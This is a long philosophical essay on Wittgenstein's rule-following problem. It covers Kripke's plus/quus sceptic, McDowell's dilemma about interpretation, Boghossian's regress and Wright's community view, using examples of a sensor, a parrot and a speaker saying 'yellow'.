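# Can a mechanical response be meaningful? Rules, correctness and the basic level of behaviour

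## What does it take for a response to be correct?

The rule-following problem is the problem of saying what makes one use of a word right and another wrong, given that people mostly use words without stopping to think how. Its main source is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and philosophers have argued about it intensively since the early 1980s. The problem concerns words as well as explicit rules, such as those of chess, because meaning something by a word is much like following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the parallel with two examples. Someone who follows the rule "add 2" and has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 goes on correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Someone who means blue by "blue" applies it correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato.

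A light sensor, a parrot and a woman who speaks English can each produce the word "yellow" in front of a yellow flower. The sensor plays a recording of the word through a loudspeaker whenever light of the right wavelengths reaches it. The parrot's owner trained it to squawk "yellow" at yellow things by rewarding it with seeds. The woman, when asked the flower's colour, answers as promptly as the parrot does and with about as little deliberation.

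Wanderer's *Parrots* recounts that the American philosopher Robert Brandom likes to introduce his views by asking what separates a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things from a human reporter who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a standing tendency to respond to one kind of thing differently from the rest, and so does the sensor. Brandom is expounding Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier American philosopher who wrote on what it takes to observe something. On Brandom's account, Sellars had no need to distinguish the sensor from the parrot for this purpose. The parrot presumably has sensations and the sensor has none, but neither is a genuine observer.

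A white flower under a yellowish lamp shows the difference better than a yellow one. Suppose the sensor, the parrot and the woman all produce "yellow". The sensor did what its circuit does with light of that kind. Its owner may call it faulty, but she is judging it by what she bought it for, and would have been pleased if she had wanted a detector of yellowish light. The parrot's owner withholds the seed, and after a few such evenings the bird's habits change and it squawks less at white things. The woman carries the flower to the window and says, "Oh, it's white. I was wrong." She counts her response as a mistake, not just as unusual for her. It seems to have been a mistake before she checked, and would have been one even if she had never checked.

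Her different output counts as a mistake because by "yellow" she means yellow, and the flower isn't yellow. But this mostly names what needs explaining. Something has to make it the case that she means yellow and not "yellow, or white under a lamp", since her remark was correct on that second meaning. Saying that her thoughts fix what her word means doesn't help, because beliefs and intentions raise the same question. If she intends to go to the theatre on Wednesday, going accords with the intention and staying at home does not, and one can ask what makes that so. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that sceptical arguments about meaning depend on features of content and not on what carries it, so if they work against words, they work against thoughts too.

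### Four things "correct" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "correct" has several senses. A remark may be correct because it is true, because it accords with what the speaker means by her words, because other people approve of it, or because it is what she ought to say. When she calls a yellow flower "yellow" in daylight, all four usually hold, so nobody needs to distinguish them. But a remark can be correct in one sense and not in another, and a fair number of confusions about rules begin with a slide between senses.

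Truth and accord with meaning are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a visitor learned her English colour words from a phrasebook that mistakenly gives "yellow" as the word for white. She looks at a white flower in good light and says "yellow". Taken as English, what she said is false, but she sees what colour the flower is and has used the word in accord with what she means by it. The woman under the lamp also said something false, but she was mistaken about the flower, while the visitor is mistaken about English.

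Saul Kripke, the American logician and philosopher whose 1982 book set off most of the later debate, used a sum to draw a distinction of this sort, which Ginsborg (2020) sets out in *Going on as one ought*. Someone who answers "125" to "What is 68 + 57?" takes her answer to be correct in an arithmetical sense, because 125 is the sum of the two numbers. She also takes it to be correct in what Kripke called a metalinguistic sense, because "plus", as she meant it all along, stands for a function that gives 125 for those numbers. If she had meant some other function, 125 would still be the sum, but it might be the wrong answer to her own question.

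Many writers use "correct" for "warranted" as well as for "true". The woman under the lamp said something false, but her remark was warranted because the flower looked yellow and she had no reason to suspect the lamp.

Approval, such as the seeds the parrot was given, doesn't make a response correct either. If six people sit round the table under the same lamp, they will all nod when she says "yellow", and may laugh at a guest who says "white", even though the flower is white. Some philosophers hope to explain correctness in terms of the agreement of a whole community, and this example doesn't refute them. It does rule out the cruder view that a remark is correct if the people present accept it.

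That leaves the question of what one ought to say. If a thief asks which flowerpot hides the key, and the honest answer is "the one with the yellow flower", the woman may well do right to say "the white one". Her remark is false, but "white" still means white when she says it. Ginsborg reports that Boghossian used lying to argue that any duty to call yellow things "yellow" comes from a wish to tell the truth or a moral rule against deceiving people, not from meaning. Ginsborg replies that Kripke had a different "ought" in mind, which concerned going on using a word in a way that fits one's own past use of it. He insisted that the point is how a speaker who means addition should answer if she is to keep to that meaning, not how she will answer. A liar can meet that demand, and she needs to, because her lie only works if "white" goes on meaning white. So "what she ought to say" is ambiguous,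 and whether meaning brings any "ought" with it is still disputed.

The question about the sensor, the parrot and the speaker is mainly about accord with meaning. Here, a standard of correctness is whatever makes a use of a word right or wrong, as distinct from merely usual, caused or approved. Philosophers in this debate agree that there is such a standard, in some minimal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the British philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that it is what distinguishes using a term from making a noise. Philosophers disagree about where the standard comes from.

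### Conforming to a rule and following it

A cyclist who stops at a red light only because her chain has just come off has conformed to the rule about red lights but hasn't followed it. To conform to a rule is to do something that fits it, whatever the cause, if there is one. To follow a rule, one must act because of the rule, and it is very hard to say exactly what "because" means here.

Wittgenstein draws the same distinction in the *Philosophical Investigations* with an example about reading. He imagines a trainer turning people into "reading-machines" who learn to make the right sounds at the sight of written words, whether or not they understand them. An untrained pupil looks at a word and makes a noise that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and after a while the teacher says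 that now he can read. Wittgenstein holds that, for a living pupil, it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read, unless somebody lays down a definition, such as the first of fifty correct words in a row. For a machine that turns marks into sounds, one could point to the moment when someone connected the wires. The sound the pupil made as a beginner might be indistinguishable from the one he makes as a reader, and so might whatever passes through his mind. Wittgenstein grants that when a practised reader and a pupil who is only pretending to read utter the same printed word, the same thing may take place in the consciousness of both.

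It is also easy to conform to a rule. In another example from the *Philosophical Investigations*, two members of a tribe that has no games sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game. An onlooker who knew chess would say they were playing it. Suppose instead that the two people yell and stamp their feet, and that some code translates their yells and stamps into the moves of a chess game. Wittgenstein asks what right anyone would have to call this playing. With enough freedom in choosing the code, one could translate many noisy quarrels into chess games.

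Even without a code, any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one rule. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series and has been tested on numbers up to 1000. Told to continue "add 2" past that point, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil is puzzled, because he thought he was doing what he was meant to do and going on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, with the step growing by another 2 after each further thousand. Everything the pupil wrote in his lessons fits both that rule and the teacher's.

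A classmate of his might also write 1004 after 1000, but because she is tired. She has made a slip in following the rule "add 2", and when the teacher points to it she groans and crosses it out. If he is following any rule, he has made no slip in it. So a person can follow a rule and still fail to conform to it at some step, just as the cyclist conformed without following. If nobody could ever fail to conform to a rule, it would hardly be a standard.

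A person can follow a rule, rather than merely conform to it, without having the rule in mind and consulting it. The cook with a new recipe and the visitor with her phrasebook do consult rules, but the woman who says "yellow" consults nothing, and Wittgenstein says that when he obeys a rule he obeys it "blindly". Following a rule also can't consist in having the impression that one is following it. Wittgenstein says explicitly that to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey it, and the pupil who wrote 1004 had that impression as strongly as anyone could.

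### The texts

Basil Blackwell published Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* on 1 May 1953, just over two years after his death (Perissinotto and Valeri, *The Philosophical Investigations and Its Seventieth Anniversary*, 2024). Elizabeth Anscombe and Rush Rhees edited it, with Anscombe's English translation facing the German. It consists of short numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an unnamed objector, and the remarks on rule-following run from §138 to §242. Wittgenstein says there that philosophy only describes the use of language and does not put forward theses for debate. This is one reason his readers disagree so much about what he was arguing, or whether he was arguing for anything.

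In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines a speaker who has never added numbers as large as 57, and a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should answer "5" to "68 + 57" to keep to her past meaning. Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild. The sceptic does not question the speaker's memory and allows her access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour that might settle what she meant, but challenges her to name one that makes the suggestion false. Kripke rejects every candidate, and the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke calls that conclusion "insane and intolerable" and offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way of living with the argument. He presents it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke",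 a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

In *Wittgenstein on following a rule* (1984), John McDowell argues that Kripke neglects what Wittgenstein says right after stating his paradox. The paradox is that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule, but Wittgenstein at once adds that it rests on a misunderstanding, and McDowell takes this misunderstanding to be the real subject. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes seriously the objection that McDowell's reading brings back a version of the platonism Wittgenstein was attacking, roughly the idea that a rule lays out all its applications in advance, whatever people do.

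### Two dangers

McDowell presents Wittgenstein as avoiding two dangers, and both arise in the case of the woman with the flower. One is to treat all understanding as interpretation. Wittgenstein reserves the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression with another, as the visitor's phrasebook replaces "yellow" with a word of her own language. Suppose the competent speaker does something similar, silently and very fast, and replaces "yellow" with "the colour of ripe lemons". She then has to apply those words correctly, and if that requires a further interpretation, the series of interpretations never ends.

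The other danger is to say that nothing of the kind goes on, and that she only reacts as her upbringing has trained her to. This fits better with how quickly she answers, but it describes her just as we would describe the parrot. She says "yellow" under one light and "white" under another. We can add how often she does it, what caused it and who was pleased, but the description still contains nothing that her remark under the lamp could have got wrong.

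These dangers seem to cover all the possibilities. Either something between the word and her response determines what the word requires, or nothing does. If something does, it is hard to see how it gets its own meaning. If nothing does, it is hard to see why calling a white flower "yellow" is wrong, and not just unusual.

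## Why can understanding not always be an interpretation?

If something between the word "yellow" and the woman's response determines what the word requires, she ought to be able to find it. It would have to be something she had done, thought or had in mind. Kripke's sceptic asks a speaker to look for it in the case of a sum. A sum is a better test than a flower because sums have no borderline cases.

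### Plus and quus

Kripke's sceptic describes a function, quus, that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. So 12 quus 30 is 42, but 57 quus 1 is 5. The speaker has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can replace 57 with any number larger than those she has added. When she answers 125 to 68 + 57, she has to show that her past meaning didn't require 5.

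The sceptic asks only about the past because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Kripke holds that a speaker who uses language at all can't coherently doubt that "plus", as she now uses it, denotes plus. But if nothing made it the case yesterday that she meant plus, nothing makes it the case today either. Kripke also requires an answer to the sceptic to say what fact about her constituted her meaning plus and not quus, and to show why she is justified in saying 125 and not merely guessing.

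Her past answers can't show which function she meant, because every one of them was right for both. Nor can she say that she meant the function those answers illustrate, because infinitely many functions fit any finite list, as Zalabardo (2003) explains in *Wittgenstein on Accord*. Wittgenstein had made the same point about squaring in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34. A pupil writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under 1, 2, 3, 4, and Wittgenstein remarks that this accords with the rule of squaring and with any number of other rules. One of them is n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which gives the same first four numbers and then 49, where squaring gives 25. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201*, whose title uses the German abbreviation for the *Investigations*, concludes that Kripke could have taken most of his main idea from this passage, though he got it from the American philosopher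 Nelson Goodman.

People can obey at least some colour orders without consulting a mental image. The *Blue Book* considers the suggestion that someone ordered to fetch a red flower from a meadow carries a red image in his mind and compares the flowers with it. Wittgenstein responds with the order "imagine a red patch". Nobody supposes that to obey this order you must first imagine another red patch to use as a pattern.

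When an image comes to mind, it does not determine how to apply it. In the *Investigations*, someone hears the word "cube", pictures a drawing of a cube, and points to a triangular prism. The prism seems not to fit the drawing, but it is easy to imagine a method of projection that makes it fit. He could also picture the method of projection, as two cubes joined by lines, but he can imagine different applications of that picture too. An image of two heaps of marbles pushed together would not rule out quus either, and neither would a characteristic feeling. Kripke supposes that the speaker gets a special kind of headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign, and asks how it would help her choose between 125 and 5.

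Her best reply is probably that she relied on instructions, not on examples or pictures. She told herself to add x and y by counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, putting the heaps together and counting them all. Kripke lets her say that these instructions are "engraved on my mind as on a slate". The sceptic doesn't dispute that they are there, or that she reads them correctly. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times, so she may have meant quount by it. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless somebody made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it. In that case, to quount it is to answer "5". If she meant quount, her instructions give 5 when one heap has 68 marbles and the other has 57.

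She can explain "count" in other words, but the sceptic can reinterpret those words too. According to Zalabardo, her explanations eventually reach signs whose use she has specified only by a finite list of examples, so even the most careful instructions are as open to reinterpretation as her past answers.

Kripke argues that we can't settle the matter by pointing out that plus is a much simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what she meant only if there is a fact that makes one of them correct, and she was looking for that fact. He also rejects the idea that she meant plus because she was disposed to give sums, since what she would answer doesn't settle what she should answer.

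### The regress

The exchange about "count" is an instance of a more general argument, which a signpost shows with less arithmetic. It goes like this:

1. A signpost is a painted board on a pole, and walkers could go by it in more than one way. Wittgenstein asks where it says whether to follow the direction of its finger or the opposite one.
2. Suppose that a walker understands it by interpreting it, in Wittgenstein's sense. She puts another expression in its place, such as "go the way the finger points".
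3. That is also an expression, and people could go by it in more than one way. Wittgenstein imagines someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.
4. So she needs another interpretation, perhaps "from the wrist towards the fingertip", and "from" and "towards" are words that she has to understand as well.

In *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, Swindlehurst gives the argument as it applies to rules in general. If following a rule always required an interpretation, a person would have to apply a second rule to determine what following the first amounted to in this case. They would then need a third rule to apply the second, and so on.

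The series of interpretations wouldn't settle which way the walker should go even if she could run through infinitely many of them in a second. Each would leave the question open unless the next one settled it, and the next would have the same problem. Wittgenstein says in §198 that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Similarly, a coat doesn't stay up by hanging from a hook that hangs from another hook if none of the hooks is fixed to a wall.

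Wittgenstein begins section 201 by recalling this result as "our paradox". He adds that if we can make out any action to accord with a rule, we can also make it out to conflict with the rule, and so there would be neither accord nor conflict. *The Paradox in PU § 201* observes that no action both accords and conflicts with a rule on the same interpretation. He therefore seems to mean that writing 1004 after 1000 accords with "add 2" on one interpretation and conflicts with it on another. If nothing favours either interpretation, calling the pupil's answer correct has no more content than calling it incorrect.

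In the next paragraph Wittgenstein says there is a misunderstanding here. His evidence is that during the argument "we give one interpretation after another", as if each satisfied us until we thought of another behind it. He concludes that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, and that we can see it in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. He ends the section by restricting the word "interpretation", because people are inclined to apply it to every action according to a rule.

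The argument depends on that remark. If anything a person did in response to a sign counted as interpreting it, understanding would always involve interpretation by definition, and no regress would follow. A woman who picks a yellow flower when she hears "yellow" would have interpreted the word by picking the flower, and the flower isn't a further sign that she has to understand. The regress starts only if she adds something like another sign to the first.

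### McDowell's dilemma

McDowell (1984) argues that anyone who keeps the assumption that understanding is always interpretation has two options, both hopeless. They can let the regress of interpretations continue, but then they have to accept the paradox that nobody means anything by any word. Or they can say that the regress ends with an interpretation that needs no interpreting. Wittgenstein describes the wish behind this second option in the *Blue Book*: every sign is capable of interpretation, but the meaning mustn't be, because it is "the last interpretation".

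It is hard to say what a last interpretation would be like. Wittgenstein's remarks on machines in §§193 and 194 of the *Investigations* describe the kind of picture that tempts people when they try to imagine one. An engineer draws a crank and a piston to show how the piston moves when the crank turns. Nobody who reads the drawing allows for the parts bending, breaking off or melting, although the parts of any actual machine might. The movements can therefore seem more firmly fixed in the drawn machine than in the iron one, as if they were mysteriously present in it already. Someone who takes this literally ends up imagining a machine of impossibly hard material that has somehow made all its movements in advance.

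McDowell calls the corresponding idea about meaning "the super-rigid machinery". On this picture, to understand "add 2" is to connect one's mind to a machine that has already arrived at 1002, and at every later number, whatever anybody is inclined to write. Wittgenstein treats this as a myth. The drawing of a machine does fix the machine's movements in a sense in which the iron machine doesn't, but that is because engineers use drawings in a certain way and ignore the possibility of melting. The drawing is itself a sign with a use, so nobody can learn from it what makes one use of a sign correct.

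McDowell calls the choice between the paradox and the machine "the dilemma". It arises only for people who assume that all understanding is interpretation, so anyone who gives up that assumption doesn't have to choose. People who have given it up face a separate danger, which is to suppose that the basic level has no norms and contains only behaviour, feeling and their causes.

### Does Kripke ignore the second paragraph?

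McDowell's charge of neglect against Kripke rests on reading the paradox as a reductio ad absurdum. If understanding were always interpretation, nobody would mean anything. But people do mean things, so understanding isn't always interpretation. Kripke's Wittgenstein instead accepts that no fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant plus, and appeals to the conditions under which a community lets its members say that someone meant it.

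The text supports McDowell to the extent that a writer who says "there is a misunderstanding here" is not endorsing the argument he has just given. But on Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein doesn't endorse all of it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson was the first to insist on separating two conclusions. The basic one is that no facts of the kind the sceptic looks for constitute a speaker's meaning something. The radical one is that nobody ever means anything. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion and rejects the radical one. The second paragraph of §201 rejects a paradox on which there would be neither accord nor conflict, so it could be rejecting only the radical conclusion.

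*The Paradox in PU § 201* partly defends Kripke. It suggests that he passed over the rest of the section because he didn't see in it a solution to his own problem, which was how anyone can tell whether she adds or quadds. This defence has some merit, because learning that her grasp of the rule was not an interpretation doesn't tell the speaker which rule it was. The essay also argues that some of Kripke's critics themselves neglect the third part of §201, the remark about the word "interpretation".

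A narrower version of McDowell's charge seems to me harder to answer than the original.

 

Kripke surveys past answers, images, feelings and sentences, and each of these sorts answers into right and wrong only if someone takes it in one way and not another. In a later essay, McDowell calls the assumption behind such a survey the "master thesis". According to this thesis, whatever a person has in her mind can sort things outside her mind into those that accord with it and those that don't only if she interprets it in one of various possible ways. The master thesis is wider than Wittgenstein's definition of interpretation, because it covers pictures and feelings as well as expressions. If the second paragraph of §201 counts against the master thesis, it also counts against Kripke's basic conclusion.

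### Two objections to both readings

Zalabardo agrees that Kripke relies on the master thesis, but complains that Kripke never argues for it. Someone could hold that the mind grasps universals directly, so that a person can have in mind the property of being square itself, and not just a picture of a square or a sentence about squares. A picture sorts objects only under some interpretation, whereas the property by its nature divides them into the things that have it and the things that don't. Likewise, the addition function gives 125 for 68 and 57 without anyone having to interpret it. Zalabardo calls this the platonist account. Kripke comes near it only at the end of his survey, when he discusses the German logician Gottlob Frege. There he assumes that a person grasps such an abstract thing by having an idea in her mind that stands for it, which allows him to ask what makes the idea stand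 for plus. A platonist who thinks that the function itself is present to the mind will reject that assumption.

Zalabardo thinks McDowell fares worse. Once McDowell drops the master thesis, he allows that a person can have in mind something that by its very identity sorts uses into correct and incorrect, which is what the platonist already held. McDowell tries to distinguish his view by describing the platonist as someone who starts on the regress and stops it with a last interpretation. Zalabardo answers that the platonist never starts on it. This sharpens the worry about platonism that *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* also takes seriously. It is a good objection to McDowell's treatment of the super-rigid machine taken alone, but it doesn't show that the two positions are the same. On McDowell's account, only someone brought up in a practice can have "add 2" in mind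 with its meaning, while the platonist's universals need no practice. Whether that difference matters depends on what practices contribute to meaning.

Zalabardo's own reading starts from two passages that seem to conflict. In §140 Wittgenstein says that a picture of a cube puts us "at most under a psychological, not a logical, compulsion", and he seems to doubt that anyone knows what the logical kind would be. Yet when someone says in §195 that the future use of a word is in some sense present when one grasps its meaning, he replies, "But of course it is". Zalabardo finds the explanation in an earlier case, where one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula n² + n − 1 occurred to him, or he felt a quick intake of breath. Any of this could happen without his understanding the series. Zalabardo thinks that Wittgenstein rejects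 the natural inference that understanding is a further process behind these, in which the mind grasps the infinite series itself. On this reading, the formula's occurring to him and the intake of breath are the only processes there are. In the right circumstances people count them as understanding, and then there is nothing wrong with saying that he grasped the whole series in a flash.

Zalabardo's reading explains better than McDowell's why Wittgenstein is hostile to the idea in one place and relaxed about it in another. It also fits well with Wittgenstein's remark in the *Brown Book*, dictated in 1934–35, that if a parrot had uttered the formula, we would not say that it could continue the series. But Kripke's sceptic will ask which circumstances are the right ones for counting someone as having grasped plus and not quus, and it is not obvious that Wittgenstein, as Zalabardo reads him,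 has an answer.

Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects to how Kripke and McDowell treat the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. Both take his case to raise a question about applying a rule that somebody already grasps, but Ginsborg points out that he is still learning. Many sections earlier in Wittgenstein's text, a teacher guided his hand as he copied the numerals 0 to 9, and he learned to write the series of natural numbers before anybody introduced the order "+1". At that stage he had no expression whose meaning he could put into practice. McDowell might say that the pupil had a rule without words for it. Ginsborg thinks it more plausible that children come to grasp such rules by continuing series, so the ability to continue a series comes first and explains the grasp of the rule. She proposes that the pupil goes wrong because what he writes does not fit what he did before,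 in a sense of "fit" that needs no rule.

If Ginsborg is right, the regress doesn't arise in the most elementary cases, since a child who has no rule yet has nothing to interpret, but it still arises for the teacher. In §186 someone suggests that the right step is the one that accords with the order as the teacher meant it. Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher, when he gave the order, also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. The teacher knows what "+2" means, if anyone does, yet he didn't think of those steps when he gave the order. So Ginsborg corrects a common picture of the pupil, but the question Kripke takes from these pages doesn't depend on that picture.

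### Boghossian's regress

Even if someone answered the sceptic, and the speaker could simply have general thoughts and intentions with definite contents, we would still need to explain how the speaker acts on them. Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of how I can tell which rule I used to follow from the question of how I can tell what the rule I grasp requires of me here. Kripke's sceptic asks the first question. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) finds a regress that begins with the second.

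His example is a man who has resolved to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as he receives it. For him to follow this rule, and not merely conform to it, the rule must be his reason for replying. On the obvious account, this means he has an intention with the rule as its content. Because that intention is general, to act on it he has to think, however fleetingly, "this is an email that I have just received", and conclude that he should answer it now. That is an inference, and to infer is to follow a rule, roughly: from "if C, do A" and "C", conclude "do A". If following any rule means acting on an intention, he needs a second intention with this rule of inference as its content. To act on the second intention, he has to infer what it requires in the present case, which takes a third intention, and so on without end, so he could never answer the email.

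The argument resembles Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise who won't accept a conclusion until Achilles has written down one more premise. Boghossian takes Carroll's problem to be about what justifies a rule of inference, whereas his own problem arises even for bad rules. A gambler who follows the fallacious rule of betting on black after a long run of red also has to get from the rule to a particular bet.

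Boghossian sets out the difficulty as five claims that can't all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to be in a mental state with a general content, such as an intention.
4. Acting on such a state involves inferring what it requires in the circumstances.
5. Inferring involves following a rule.

Boghossian thinks that the only plausible way out, short of scepticism, is to give up the third claim, and he reads §219 of the *Investigations* as reaching the same conclusion. There someone says that a rule, once it has a particular meaning, traces the lines along which people are to follow it through the whole of space. Wittgenstein asks how it would help if this were so, and ends, "I obey the rule blindly." Such lines would surely satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but Boghossian thinks they don't explain how anyone gets from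 the rule to a particular act.

He also thinks this is what Wittgenstein meant by needing a rule to interpret a rule, but the text gives this reading less support. The narrow sense of "interpretation" at the end of §201 fits a regress about signs better than one about general thoughts. Still, the two regresses have the same form. Each puts something between the rule and the act that a person can use only by doing again what it was meant to explain.

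Giving up the third claim is also difficult, because Boghossian sees no alternative to it except dispositions, and he thinks Kripke's objections to those succeed. Moving the inference from the person's thoughts to her brain doesn't help, because if a brain state represents the rule, something still has to apply the general rule to the case at hand. He also can't settle for the conclusion that nobody follows rules, since he reached it by deductive inference. He calls this an "antinomy", and ends by wondering whether we must take applying a rule as basic, with no inference in between, which would mean giving up the fourth claim.

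Other philosophers reject different parts of the set. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris denies that reasoning is essentially a matter of following rules. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the view that following a rule is acting on an intention to accord with it. Alex Miller, whose 2015 reply Swindlehurst reports and develops, argues that Boghossian has misread the word "blindly". On Miller's reading, Wittgenstein contrasts following a rule blindly with following it on the basis of an interpretation, not with following it intentionally. The man with the emails can therefore still have his intention and act on it without needing a further rule to get from the intention to the action.

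According to Swindlehurst, the man gets from the rule he accepts to the reply he writes through his training in a custom. This stops the regress, because the training isn't another thing he has to apply. But the parrot also learned to squawk at a yellow flower through training, without following a rule. Swindlehurst's account therefore works only if the custom adds something that rewarding the parrot with seeds did not.

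## Why does a trained reaction on its own seem to lack a standard?

The regress starts only if something has to come between the word and the response, so the quickest way to stop it is to say that nothing does. On this view, the woman sees a yellow flower and reacts as her parents and teachers trained her to, and perhaps that training needs nothing added to it. Wittgenstein often writes as if he held this view. In §217 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines running out of justifications for following a rule the way he does. He has reached bedrock, his spade is turned, and he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

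McDowell quotes an example from the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a posthumous collection of Wittgenstein's notes, in which a drowning man shouts "Help!" If asked how he knows what the word means, the man could only answer, "that's how I react in this situation". Wittgenstein adds that he himself knows what "green" means in the same way.

A drowning man who shouts "Help!" doesn't consult his reasons for choosing that word. A gull caught by a dog also shrieks without consulting reasons, but its shriek can't be right or wrong. If saying "green" were a reaction of that kind, saying it in front of grass would be no more correct than saying it in front of snow.

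Wittgenstein doesn't seem to accept this consequence. In the same notes, he is asked the colour of a flower and answers "red" with absolute certainty. He compares this certainty with the rigidity of a measuring rod, which has to stay rigid to be used for measuring. He also writes there that following according to the rule is fundamental to the language-game, his term for language together with the activities it belongs to. In §289 of the *Investigations* he says that using an expression without a justification doesn't mean using it "without right". These remarks show that he thought some uses of a word were still right at bedrock, where justifications have run out. They don't explain how a trained reaction could be right, so it can still seem that only behaviour and feelings are left at that point.

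### Wright's view of 1980

The British philosopher Crispin Wright came close to that conclusion in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), the book McDowell mainly criticises. Wright begins with an idea most people find natural, that when the woman learned "yellow" she took on a commitment, much like signing a contract, which covers flowers she hasn't seen yet. If so, the meaning of "yellow" already settles whether the word is right for the next flower, whatever she or anyone else goes on to accept. This makes its correctness ratification-independent. Wright thinks Wittgenstein wanted to keep the idea of a commitment and drop the ratification-independence.

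Wright's argument starts with a single speaker learning the word "yellow". She could have taken each of her teachers' samples and explanations in more than one way, so learning the word looks like making what he calls "an inspired guess" at the pattern they had in mind. From then on she follows the pattern she guessed. But whenever she looks carefully and sincerely says "yellow", it will seem to her that she is following it. Wright sees no room here for a difference between following her pattern and seeming to, and without that difference she has no standard.

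Other people seem to supply the missing standard. If everyone else calls the flower white, in daylight and after a second look, and they can't persuade her, she is plainly out of step with them. Wright asks whether she has also failed to see how a shared pattern continues. She has only if the others do see how it continues, and the community is in the same position with its pattern as she was with hers. Whatever it agrees on after due care will seem to it to fit what it means by the word. An individual can therefore be wrong by the community's standard, but Wright argues that for the community itself there is "no authority, so no standard to meet", and so it goes neither right nor wrong.

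The case of the six people under the yellowish lamp doesn't refute this view. Wright gives authority to "securable" assent, and nobody can secure assent to "yellow" once somebody carries the flower to the window. He can allow that most speakers are wrong on a given evening, because they would change their minds if they looked again. He denies only that their final verdict has to meet any further standard.

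Anyone who thinks a trained reaction has a standard of its own has to say what makes the reaction correct or incorrect, without imagining that the rule has somehow already taken every step. In *Rule-Following without Reasons*, Wright (2007) calls this way of thinking about logic and mathematics "a kind of cavalier realism", though his own alternative had changed by then.

Wright also had a more general reason for his view. He held that people can have only the understanding that they can show to one another in what they do. McDowell takes him to mean behaviour that an observer could describe without knowing the language. Such an observer could record that the woman makes the sound "yellow" near lemons and daffodils, and predict that she will make it near the next daffodil. But he could not tell from his notes that she was committed to making it, or that she would be wrong not to.

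The view has a consequence that is difficult to accept. Suppose a yellow flower opens on an uninhabited island and withers before anyone lands. Most people would say that it was yellow even though nobody saw it. If the right use of the word depends on a verdict, and nobody gives one, it is hard to see what makes it true that the flower was yellow. McDowell describes this consequence as a kind of idealism, as Wright himself had in 1982. Wright could reply that people would have called the flower yellow if they had landed in time, but then its being yellow would consist in what people would have said about it.

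### Bring me a yellow flower

In §460 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who is told "Bring me a yellow flower" and comes back with one. He asks whether the man could justify his choice by saying that when he heard the order, this flower "gave me a feeling of satisfaction". Wittgenstein suggests that the person who gave the order would have to reply that she hadn't sent him for the flower that would give him that feeling.

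Kripke thought this was an indirect reference to Bertrand Russell's account of desire, on which, roughly, what someone wanted is whatever ends his restlessness. McDowell thinks it also shows that the man can't be acting on an understanding that only he has access to, because a private feeling that the flower fits doesn't make it the flower that the order called for.

McDowell then writes a second version, which he says would have been fully in character for Wittgenstein. The order is the same, but this time the man says he has brought the flower because it "received approval from all the bystanders". Again the other person would have to reply that she hadn't sent him for the flower everyone else would approve of.

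In both versions the man gives a reason that would fit a different request. If she had asked for the flower that pleased him most, or the one the bystanders would applaud, a white flower might have been right. But she asked for a yellow one, so only a yellow flower fulfils her request, whether the bystanders clap or groan.

McDowell uses the example to protect a distinction between two remarks, "This is yellow" and "Most speakers of English would call this 'yellow'". The first is about a flower and the second is about English speakers, so one checks the first by looking at the flower and the second by asking some of those speakers. The remarks are easy to treat as equivalent because, in ordinary circumstances, both are true of the same flowers. But a French gardener can believe that a tulip is yellow without having any opinion about English.

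The second remark also couldn't explain what the first one means. If "This is yellow" meant that most speakers would say "This is yellow", each speaker would be making a claim about what the others would say, and none of them would be talking about the flower.

The distinction doesn't imply that words have their meanings independently of people. If English speakers started using "yellow" for white things and kept it up for a century, the word would come to mean white, and a gardener of that time who called a white tulip "yellow" would be speaking the truth. The new usage would change what his remark meant, but not the colour of the tulip.

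### The argument against a norm-free basic level

McDowell offers an obvious reply on Wright's behalf. Someone who reports that most speakers would call a flower yellow isn't calling it yellow herself, whereas the woman who says "This is yellow" is. McDowell thinks this only postpones the serious question, which is whether anyone can call a thing yellow on Wright's account.

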